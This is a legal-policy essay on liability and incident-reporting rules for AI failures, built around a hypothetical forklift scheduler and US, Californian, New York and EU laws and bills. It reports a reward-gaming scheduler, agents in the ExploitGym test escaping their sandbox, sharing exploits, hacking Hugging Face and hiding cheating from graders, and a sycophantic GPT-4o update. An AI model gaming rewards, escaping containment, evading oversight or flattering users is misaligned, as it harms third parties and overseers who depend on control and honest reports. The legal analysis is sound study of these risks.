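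But containment works better on a system that seldom tries to get out. Suppose agents probe a barrier in 1% of runs, and 1% of those attempts succeed. 10,000 runs will produce about one escape. If faulty graders raise the share of runs with an attempt to 30%, the same barrier will let through about 30. The real result could easily be worse, because this calculation treats attempts as independent, and the ExploitGym agents told one another what they had found.

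Rolling back or switching off a model also does nothing to prevent the same failure in the next one. If OpenAI had restored the old GPT-4o and then trained its next update on the same mixture of rewards, the flattery would probably have returned.

When a model trains in a sandbox, the sandbox's isolation is part of the training. Closing a hole in the sandbox stops training from rewarding the model for using that hole. But if the model has already been rewarded for looking for holes, as OpenAI's research model had, changing that habit will take further training.

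## Who is liable when a trained system causes harm

None of these fixes compensates a person who has already been hurt. To be compensated, she usually has to persuade a court that a company or another person is legally responsible, and how lawyers describe the failure can affect her case at several points.

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells an AI system that schedules driverless forklifts in warehouses. The company trained it in a simulator with no people and gave it one point for every pallet moved. The system learned to send the next forklift into a loading bay as soon as the last pallet was off the lorry, because waiting lowered its score. Nobody at the company had asked for this or noticed it. A lorry driver goes back into the bay for her phone, and a forklift breaks her leg. Her losses come to $200,000.

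### Carelessness, bad design and the chain of causes

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose from a pier. On his test, leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely do the sum, but it captures the trade-off they are making.

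Suppose the software company could have added people to its simulator and penalised forklifts for entering an occupied bay. The work would have cost $250,000, and slower loading would have cost its customers another $150,000. If a reasonable engineer would have expected the change to prevent four injuries costing $200,000 each across all the warehouses, the expected saving was $800,000 against a total cost of $400,000, and the company was careless to leave it out. If the engineer would have expected it to prevent only one injury, it was reasonable to leave it out.

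Foreseeability matters because the engineer has to be able to make that estimate before the accident. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if they couldn't have predicted the exact events. Nobody could have foreseen the forgotten phone, but anyone who has visited a warehouse can foresee a forklift hitting someone on foot.

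A claim for a design defect concerns the product more than the company's conduct. A cracked axle on one forklift is a manufacturing defect, while a guard rail missing from the whole range is a design defect. Every copy of a trained model normally has the same weights, so a behavior learned in training looks much more like a design defect. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In California, a 1978 decision about a construction loader gives the injured person two other routes. She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or she can show that the design caused her injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

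American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over its chatbot app, but this was an early ruling in one case.

Even a careless company can escape liability if a superseding cause, meaning a later event that replaces its carelessness as the legal cause, leads to the injury. Suppose a builder leaves a hole in the pavement without a barrier. If a pedestrian falls in, the builder is liable. The same is probably true if a crowd jostles her in, because crowds often jostle people. But if an enemy deliberately throws her in, a court may well treat the enemy's act as a superseding cause.

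### What each description does to the driver's claim

Saying "the scheduler acted on its own" suggests that an independent actor came between the company's work and the injury.

The argument is weak for two reasons. First, courts generally treat a machine as something its owner or maker is using, and they don't treat a spontaneous brake failure as breaking the chain of causation. Second, even a person's act doesn't normally break the chain if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A babysitter who leaves a toddler alone with matches, for example, can't avoid liability by blaming the toddler for the fire. Similarly, if the danger of the scheduler was that it might find a harmful way to move pallets, the company can hardly be excused because the scheduler found one.

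Saying that a system "escaped its programming" can also hurt the company that says it. A lawyer for the driver could agree that no one could control the scheduler, then ask why the company sold it.

The training account focuses on the reward. Somebody decided that it would count only pallets, which is as much a design choice as leaving off a guard rail. The account also helps the driver show that the harm was foreseeable, because researchers have known since at least the circling boat of 2016 that systems exploit rewards of this kind. The driver doesn't have to prove that anyone could have predicted the particular shortcut. When a system is rewarded for speed and not penalized for danger, unsafe shortcuts are an obvious thing to check for.

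Her lawyers would have more trouble with other failures. If the reward had correctly penalised collisions but every simulated person had worn an orange vest, the system might have learned to avoid orange vests. Her lawyers would then have to argue that the range of training situations was too narrow, and an expert would have to explain why the company should have varied the clothing. A claim based on emergent misalignment would be harder still. Before Betley and colleagues published their results in 2025, it would have been unfair to expect an ordinary developer to know that training on insecure code could produce a model that talks about enslaving humans. A developer who made the same mistake after publication would have less excuse.

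### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame the machine involved Air Canada's chatbot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, recounts the case from a BBC report. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. When he applied, the airline refused because its policy required him to apply before flying.

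Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up this position as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The BBC report attributed those words to the airline, which may never have put the point as boldly as the headlines suggested.

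Rivers rejected the argument. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a "static page or a chatbot", and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers could decide the case without knowing that or how the chatbot was trained, because the airline had published a false statement about its own policy to a customer. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but it would be surprising if a higher court were more willing to accept that a chatbot is responsible for its own statements.

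### California bars one defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

The law barred this defence even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that there were no examples of a defendant winning with it. One of the law's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, wanted to avoid decades of litigation while social media companies tried out new theories for why their machines were not to blame.

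The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They said they understood its purpose but feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of other people. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove everything they had to prove before, and that defendants could still rebut it.

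The committee's summary of the April 2025 text mentions no clause to that effect, but the enacted law has one. It preserves other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, the three subjects the business groups had listed.

The forklift company may not tell a California jury that the scheduler, rather than the company, caused the injury, but that clause lets it argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated what the scheduler would do. The two arguments can rest on the same evidence, and a jury might find it hard to tell them apart. But the driver's lawyers can challenge the permitted argument by asking what the reward was and what was already known about rewards like it.

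A much larger case may test this. P. A. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, wrote in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI had already faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by September, and that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

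OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stresses that the agents "were not instructed to target Hugging Face". That would be a good answer to a claim that OpenAI meant to attack, but it does little against a claim of carelessness, which doesn't require intent. OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded probing and cheating seems far more relevant to carelessness, as does the fact that its staff saw the message board in May and June. The company would presumably reply that it learned what the training had rewarded only when it looked back after the attack.

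Lopez points out that California at least knew whom to sue. He worries about an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills, so that nobody can find out who started it. He acknowledges that no one has documented such a system. If one appeared, neither description of the failure would help much in identifying a defendant.

### The European rule on unexpected behaviour

European law will soon make the driver's case easier to prove. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive that replaces rules from 1985, makes manufacturers liable even if no one was careless. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

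Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a forklift or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Recital 32 is the passage closest to the idea that a system "escaped its programming". Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and they guide courts but aren't binding by themselves. Under this one, a company that builds a product capable of "unexpected behaviour" is still liable for the resulting harm. Calling the system unpredictable therefore doesn't excuse the company, and may describe the defect itself.

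The recital has a gap that a defence lawyer could try to use. The sentence comes after one about products that learn after they go on sale, and under article 7, courts must similarly consider the effect of a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. The forklift scheduler doesn't continue to learn, because its weights were fixed before the company sold it, like those of most commercial models. But this shouldn't protect the company, since behaviour learned before the sale is part of the product's design, which article 7 also covers.

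Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates that remain under their control. If the scheduler had learned its harmful behaviour from a later update, as GPT-4o learned to flatter users from the April 2025 update, the company would still be liable for the injury.

An injured person would expect to struggle to prove their case, because the company owns the reward code, logs and saved versions. The directive deals with this problem in stages.

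1. The driver presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the company does disclose it but the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the driver needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.
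4. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The European Parliament and Council cite having to explain "the inner workings of an AI system" as an example of such a difficulty. The driver might therefore win without explaining how the system was trained. If anyone had to explain that in detail, it would be the company trying to rebut the presumption.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Purely financial loss does not count, so Moffatt could not have recovered his fare this way. Hugging Face could not have claimed either, because it is a company.

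### Which countries are ready

The directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December in the published text. Because a directive is an instruction to governments, each country has to pass its own law.

The fullest survey is the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline. Germany and Austria have both acted since then. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses, reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and that Germany published it on 27 October. An Austrian ministry has drafted a law, but on 4 December the parliament's website still showed no government bill.

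| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The table shows each country's position in late summer, except for Germany and Austria. Slovakia and the Netherlands were well advanced by then and may have finished since.

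The delay matters to injured people because a person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. If the accident happened in a country that was late in writing the directive into national law, the driver would have to rely on the existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also have a claim against the state for the delay. Januschewsky advises anyone releasing software now to act as if the new rules already applied.

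### Proposals to go further

The AI LEAD Act, one of several bills in Congress on the subject, would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States and settle the argument over whether such software counts as one. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley sponsored it. According to their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), injured people and attorneys general could sue developers in federal court on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. A business that uses an AI system could be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Under this bill, the forklift company would be the main target, and the warehouse would probably not be liable if it had run the scheduler as sold.

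Lopez describes a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. It would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer explained in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Under that draft, the injured person would want to prove that nobody had intended what the model did.

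European politicians disagree over how much more liability law AI needs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Her comparison is a slightly odd argument for a new law, because the product directive will soon cover AI systems as well as chargers. She also wants the law to cover testing, and her case there is stronger, because a manufacturer isn't liable under the product directive if it never put its product on the market or into service, and the Hugging Face attack came mostly from agents running on an unreleased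 model. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, thinks the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

Strict liability would go further than any rule about defects. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, explains it using the example of a tiger. In many places, the owner of a dangerous animal is liable for injuries it causes, even if the owner took precautions. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for a similar rule for the most advanced AI. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using their systems.

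Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for whatever its customers' agents do may prefer to run the business itself.

### Risky agents or tigers?

These proposals divide fairly well between two views in legal scholarship. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, set out the first in "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024). Much of the law depends on what somebody intended. AI programs, at least those of 2024, do not have intentions as people do, so a company might avoid liability by having a program do what its employees could not lawfully do.

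Ayres and Balkin propose using standards that don't depend on the program's state of mind. The law already does this with people. It can presume that a person intends the foreseeable results of his actions, or it can require reasonable care regardless of what he intended. They would apply such standards to the people and companies that design and use AI. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of such statements, not whether the chatbot meant any harm.

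Ayres and Balkin's view has a practical advantage for trained systems because it lets the forklift case go ahead without anyone settling whether the scheduler was trying to get reward. The court needs to know what risk the company created and what the company could have done about it.

Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that reasonable care is the wrong standard for advanced AI. American tort law makes people who carry out ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, liable for the harm they cause even if they took every care. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

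The two sides agree that the machine's intentions don't matter. They differ over who pays when a developer has taken reasonable care and somebody is hurt anyway. The injured person bears the loss under a standard of reasonable care, whereas Porcaro's rule places it on the developer, who can spread the cost through prices or insurance.

Porcaro's case for strict liability is strongest where courts would find it hardest to judge what reasonable care is. A judge can learn what a barge owner ought to do, but it is much harder to say how many graders a careful company should use when its own researchers disagree. Strict liability avoids that question. However, courts have traditionally been reluctant to call an activity ultrahazardous if it is in common use, and a forklift scheduler is far less dangerous than dynamite. It would be reasonable to keep ordinary negligence and product rules for systems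 like the scheduler and reserve strict liability for the models Porcaro worries about, those that can break into other companies' computers.

### The forklift under each rule

| Rule | What the driver has to show | What happens to "it acted on its own" | The company's best remaining defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The company trained or tested carelessly, and this caused her injury | The company can try it, but it is weak | Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm |
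| California law with AB 316 | Carelessness or, if software counts as a product, a defective design | The company may not argue it | The same, plus the fault of others |
| The EU directive | The scheduler was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and this caused her injury | It does not excuse the company | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | A defective design or a missing warning, for example | It would be a poor answer to a bad design | The design was reasonable |
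| Strict liability (proposed) | The scheduler caused her injury | It makes no difference | Something else caused the injury |

On the facts so far, she should win under all five. The change to the simulator was worth twice what it cost, the danger was obvious, and the public expects forklifts not to drive into people.

The amount she receives could differ. If she had walked past a red light and a court found her 20% at fault, her $200,000 would fall to $160,000 in California, and a European court could make a similar reduction. If she did nothing wrong but the warehouse had switched off a warning siren, the software company would still owe her the full amount under the EU directive, because a third party's fault does not reduce the company's liability to her. In California, the warehouse's share of the fault could reduce what the software company pays for pain and suffering, but not for her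 medical bills and lost wages.

### When the training account helps the company

Suppose the company had instead put people of all kinds into the simulator, penalised every near miss and run thousands of hours of tests. Suppose the scheduler had still learned a dangerous habit, in a way that no researcher had described. Now the company's lawyers would bring up training. They would argue that developers don't write a model's behaviour, that a correct reward can still produce a wrong goal, and that nobody knew how to prevent this one.

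This could defeat a negligence claim entirely. If a reasonable engineer would have put the chance of harm near zero, the expected loss (P × L, the probability of harm times the size of the loss) is tiny, and almost no precaution was worth its cost. In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, the driver would need an expert who could describe one, but by assumption none was known.

The answer works less well in Europe. Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that its own engineers hadn't read the papers. For software that the manufacturer can still update, the relevant period seems to extend beyond the day of sale, so papers published later would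 also count.

The development-risk defence also concerns whether people could have discovered the defect, and a company can know about a defect without knowing how to cure it. For example, every developer knows that chatbots confidently make false statements, but none has eliminated the problem. The argument that no safer design exists may therefore defeat an American design claim but fail as a development-risk defence. The company would have to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect anything better, and a warning label would not be enough to establish that. Article 7 would give the company some help, since it provides that a better product on the market, or a later upgrade, does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

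Countries may also limit the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland plans to continue excluding it altogether, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The company could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable learned behaviour in its scheduler.

Research will gradually weaken this kind of defence, since each published failure makes similar failures easier to foresee. Companies might therefore be tempted to publish less about their own models' faults. That would be a poor strategy under the European test, where another laboratory's paper counts just as much, but in an American negligence case a company's own warnings could be the most damaging evidence against it.

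A simpler weakness of the defence is that a safer design need not involve better training. The driver's expert may not know how to stop a neural network from learning to rush, but she can point out that a sensor and a few lines of ordinary code would keep any forklift out of an occupied bay, whatever the scheduler had learned. If those would have cost $500 a bay and other warehouses already used them, the company would struggle to persuade a court that no safer design was available.

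## How laws and bills define an AI failure

Liability rules apply only after an AI system has caused harm. Other laws, and a growing number of bills, aim to prevent failures by making AI companies test for them, report them or switch the system off. These laws and bills need a definition of failure, and its scope matters because a company has no duty to report anything outside it.

American law on cyberattacks suggests how hard it is to write such definitions. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, wrote that there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. It added that "pinning these terms down is what determines whether anything is enforceable."

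Drafters have mostly defined AI failures by what people told the system to do, what they intended it to do, whether the developer still had control, and how much harm followed. They seem not to have used the training signal, which is reasonable because regulators rarely see it and a high training score doesn't excuse an attack. But without it, a definition can cover reward gaming only indirectly.

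### Seven clauses on losing control

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system does any of seven things.

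The table checks four failures against the seven clauses. The last failure is the booking assistant, where the model asked for Friday but the surrounding code sent Thursday. The boat and the coin agent are far too small for the bill to cover, so the comparison tests only the wording.

| Clause | Circling boat | Agent that runs past the coin | Hugging Face break-in | Booking sent for the wrong day |
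|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming" | No | Arguable | Unclear, since OpenAI has not published the prompt | Yes, if the customer's request is an instruction |
| (B) Deviates from rules that designers or operators set | No | No | Probably | Only if a rule covered dates |
| (C) Alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation | No | No | Arguable | No |
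| (D) Operates beyond the intended scope | Probably | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| (E) Pursues goals other than the intended ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| (F) Subverts oversight or shutdown | No | No | Arguable | No |
| (G) Is otherwise unpredictable in a way "harmful to humanity" | No | No | Probably not | No |

Clause (A) is very close to the idea that an AI "escaped its programming", and it fits the boat badly because nobody had instructed the boat to finish the race. The relevant programming was the game's score, and the boat scored very well. A lawyer could call the researchers' wishes an implied instruction, but then "instruction" would mean the same as "intention", which other clauses cover.

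The coin agent is harder to classify because its reward code rewarded it only for getting the coin, although the agent never ran that code.

Clause (A) fits the booking bug best, even though an engineer would call it an ordinary bug and few people would call it a loss of control. The faulty code did exactly what its author typed, so it didn't go against its programming. But the clause also covers instructions, and the customer had asked for Friday.

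Clauses (D) and (E) depend on what people intended, and they easily cover the boat. They also cover the Hugging Face attack, even if we can't see the prompt, because OpenAI plainly did not intend its agents to steal another company's credentials. Whether clauses (C) and (F) apply depends on small questions of wording. The agents got around their network limits, which may not be the same as altering them. Some also tried to hide their cheating from the grader, which may or may not count as oversight. The bill treats an attempt as an adverse incident, so it wouldn't matter that they failed to hide it.

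A company's intentions are hard to prove. The company can describe them after the event, and a vague purpose makes it easier to argue that nothing was out of scope. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring developers to publish a model's intended uses when they release it. An unreleased research model may have no such record.

### What a broad definition costs

Only the last of the seven clauses sets a minimum level of harm, and none of them defines "operator". If the term includes customers, a model that refuses a criminal customer's order to write a virus is behaving contrary to an operator's instruction, and clause (A) would count that correct refusal as a loss-of-control scenario.

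A broad definition can also make test results misleading. Suppose two models each attempt 10,000 test tasks. The first strays slightly 300 times, for example by tidying a file nobody mentioned, and attacks an outside system 3 times. The second strays slightly 100 times and attacks 30 times. If every deviation counts, the first model has a loss-of-control rate of 3.03% and the second only 1.3%, so the second looks much safer although it attacks ten times as often. The testing programme would have to separate the trivial cases from the serious ones without guidance from the definition.

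This does limited damage in S. 2938 itself, because the bill doesn't require a model to pass any test. A developer may release a model that performed terribly, as long as it takes part in the programme and hands over the information that the Secretary of Energy requests. A developer that doesn't comply may not release the model and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The same seven clauses would cause far more trouble in a law that ordered a shutdown each time one of them applied.

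The timing of the duty may matter more than its wording. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but says it missed a chance to require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superintelligent AI. The bill may be slightly stronger than that suggests, because it defines developers to include a person who has taken steps to start a training run. But the ban covers only release outside the developer's custody, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

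The Senate sent S. 2938 to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. That may have been a newer bill, because a few days earlier *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week.

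### California and New York count the injured

California's governor signed SB 53 on the same day that the senators introduced S. 2938, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first U.S. law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The governor had vetoed a stricter predecessor in 2024.

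The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Four things count:

1. Someone gets at, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
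3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

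The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack of roughly that kind, but it injured nobody and its known damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three items do not apply. The fourth might, because some agents tried to alter the record of their work. But OpenAI saw little sign that the agents meant to fool people, so a company could reasonably conclude that the law did not require a report.

Even theft of a model's weights isn't reportable under the first item unless somebody gets hurt. That seems a serious gap, since people should be warned about a stolen model before anyone uses it. The whistleblower part of the same law defines the same phrase slightly more widely. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, damage to or loss of property is enough.

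Other duties in SB 53 apply much earlier, even before a model is released. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model getting around oversight while the company uses it internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But developers design most of the framework themselves, and they have to assess only risks on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

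The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly identical definitions, with the same four kinds of incident, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The governor has signed the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so, which means a company gains less by postponing its conclusion.

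New York's RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. California's AB 316, by contrast, bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI in a claim for damages. A lawyer might try to stretch the word "factor" to cover a model's own behaviour. But the RAISE Act doesn't give injured people a right to sue, so this argument would arise mainly in cases that the attorney general brings.

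Neither state defines "loss of control". This matters less than it might, because a loss of control counts only when death or injury follows. If someone had died and the model was faulty, a court would probably not spend long debating what the phrase means.

### Europe separates harm from control

The EU's AI Act also defines a reportable failure by its results. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

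This definition depends on the harm a system causes, not on how it came to misbehave. It includes a typing error in the harness that puts a patient in hospital, but excludes the circling boat, whose strange behavior affected only a video game.

Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The code of practice for these models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists loss of control among the risks they have to assess. It describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and gives misalignment with human intent and deception as possible sources. Under European rules, companies therefore check for loss of control in advance and report incidents according to the harm that results. This seems sensible, because tests can find a dangerous tendency before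 it has hurt anyone.

The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which would probably include the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear how far the European duties apply to a model that a company has never released.

### A kill switch bill with an exception for tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to stop those systems after a "covered incident". Companies would have 15 days to report such an incident. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

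The sponsors described the incident as an escape. In a 2026 press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, they said that GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox" and hacked into Hugging Face, and that the bill addressed the problems this incident had caused.

The text makes that doubtful, because a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a structured test.

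The government could argue that the exercise was no longer red-teaming, because the Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exercise was still a test even after it had gone badly wrong. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. GPT-5.6 Sol was a product, but the research model behind most of the attack was not. A court might or might not decide that OpenAI's other products bring the whole company under the bill.

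The dates help explain the mismatch. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill came days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Unless the sponsors had private information, they wrote this text before they knew about the case it was supposed to address.

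It also makes sense to exempt tests, because researchers need to provoke bad behaviour and would do so less often if they had to report each success to Homeland Security. California's exemption is more carefully drawn and covers only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceived its developer during a test designed to measure hacking, that deception would not be exempt. The kill switch bill could go further and exempt only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment.

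Outside testing, the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly, as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It lists four examples, among them tampering with safety restrictions and getting hold of the system's own weights, but introduces them with the word "including", which suggests that other cases count too. The flattering version of GPT-4o arguably qualifies, since OpenAI did not intend its chatbot to aim for approval at the expense of honesty. It would have been reasonable to require a report about that episode, but "loss of control" would be a strange name for it, because OpenAI restored the old version within days.

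Three other kinds of covered incident are narrower: unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage, sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, and concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Any government order would have to be proportionate.

Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that it would join Hawley's safety bill and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and that none of the three had a timetable for a vote.

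### FRONTIER and MONITOR

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on the same day as the kill switch bill. The act grew out of a longer draft from June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. It finds that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, but left out models that deceive their developers.

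The July bill put deception back and still required no harm for several kinds of incident, including unauthorised access to a model's weights and "Loss of control of such model". The bill's definitions don't explain what "loss of control" means. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) repeats the phrase without explaining it.

On one reading, a developer loses control as soon as a model gets out of its sandbox. On another, it loses control only when it can no longer stop the model, and OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time if the right people had understood what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents had obtained forbidden internet access. Under the first reading, OpenAI would probably have had to report this about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the second, or under a law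 that applies only after injuries occur, it would not have had to report anything to the government at that stage.

The first reading seems better for that reason, but it would produce many reports about small leaks. It could also discourage companies from looking for leaks, since they would only have to report the ones they discover. It would therefore need to be combined with a requirement to monitor tests.

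Like S. 2938 and both state laws, the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation, but the July text gives them no power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside every definition that depends on the threshold.

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill as one of three serious proposals in Congress at the start of December, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

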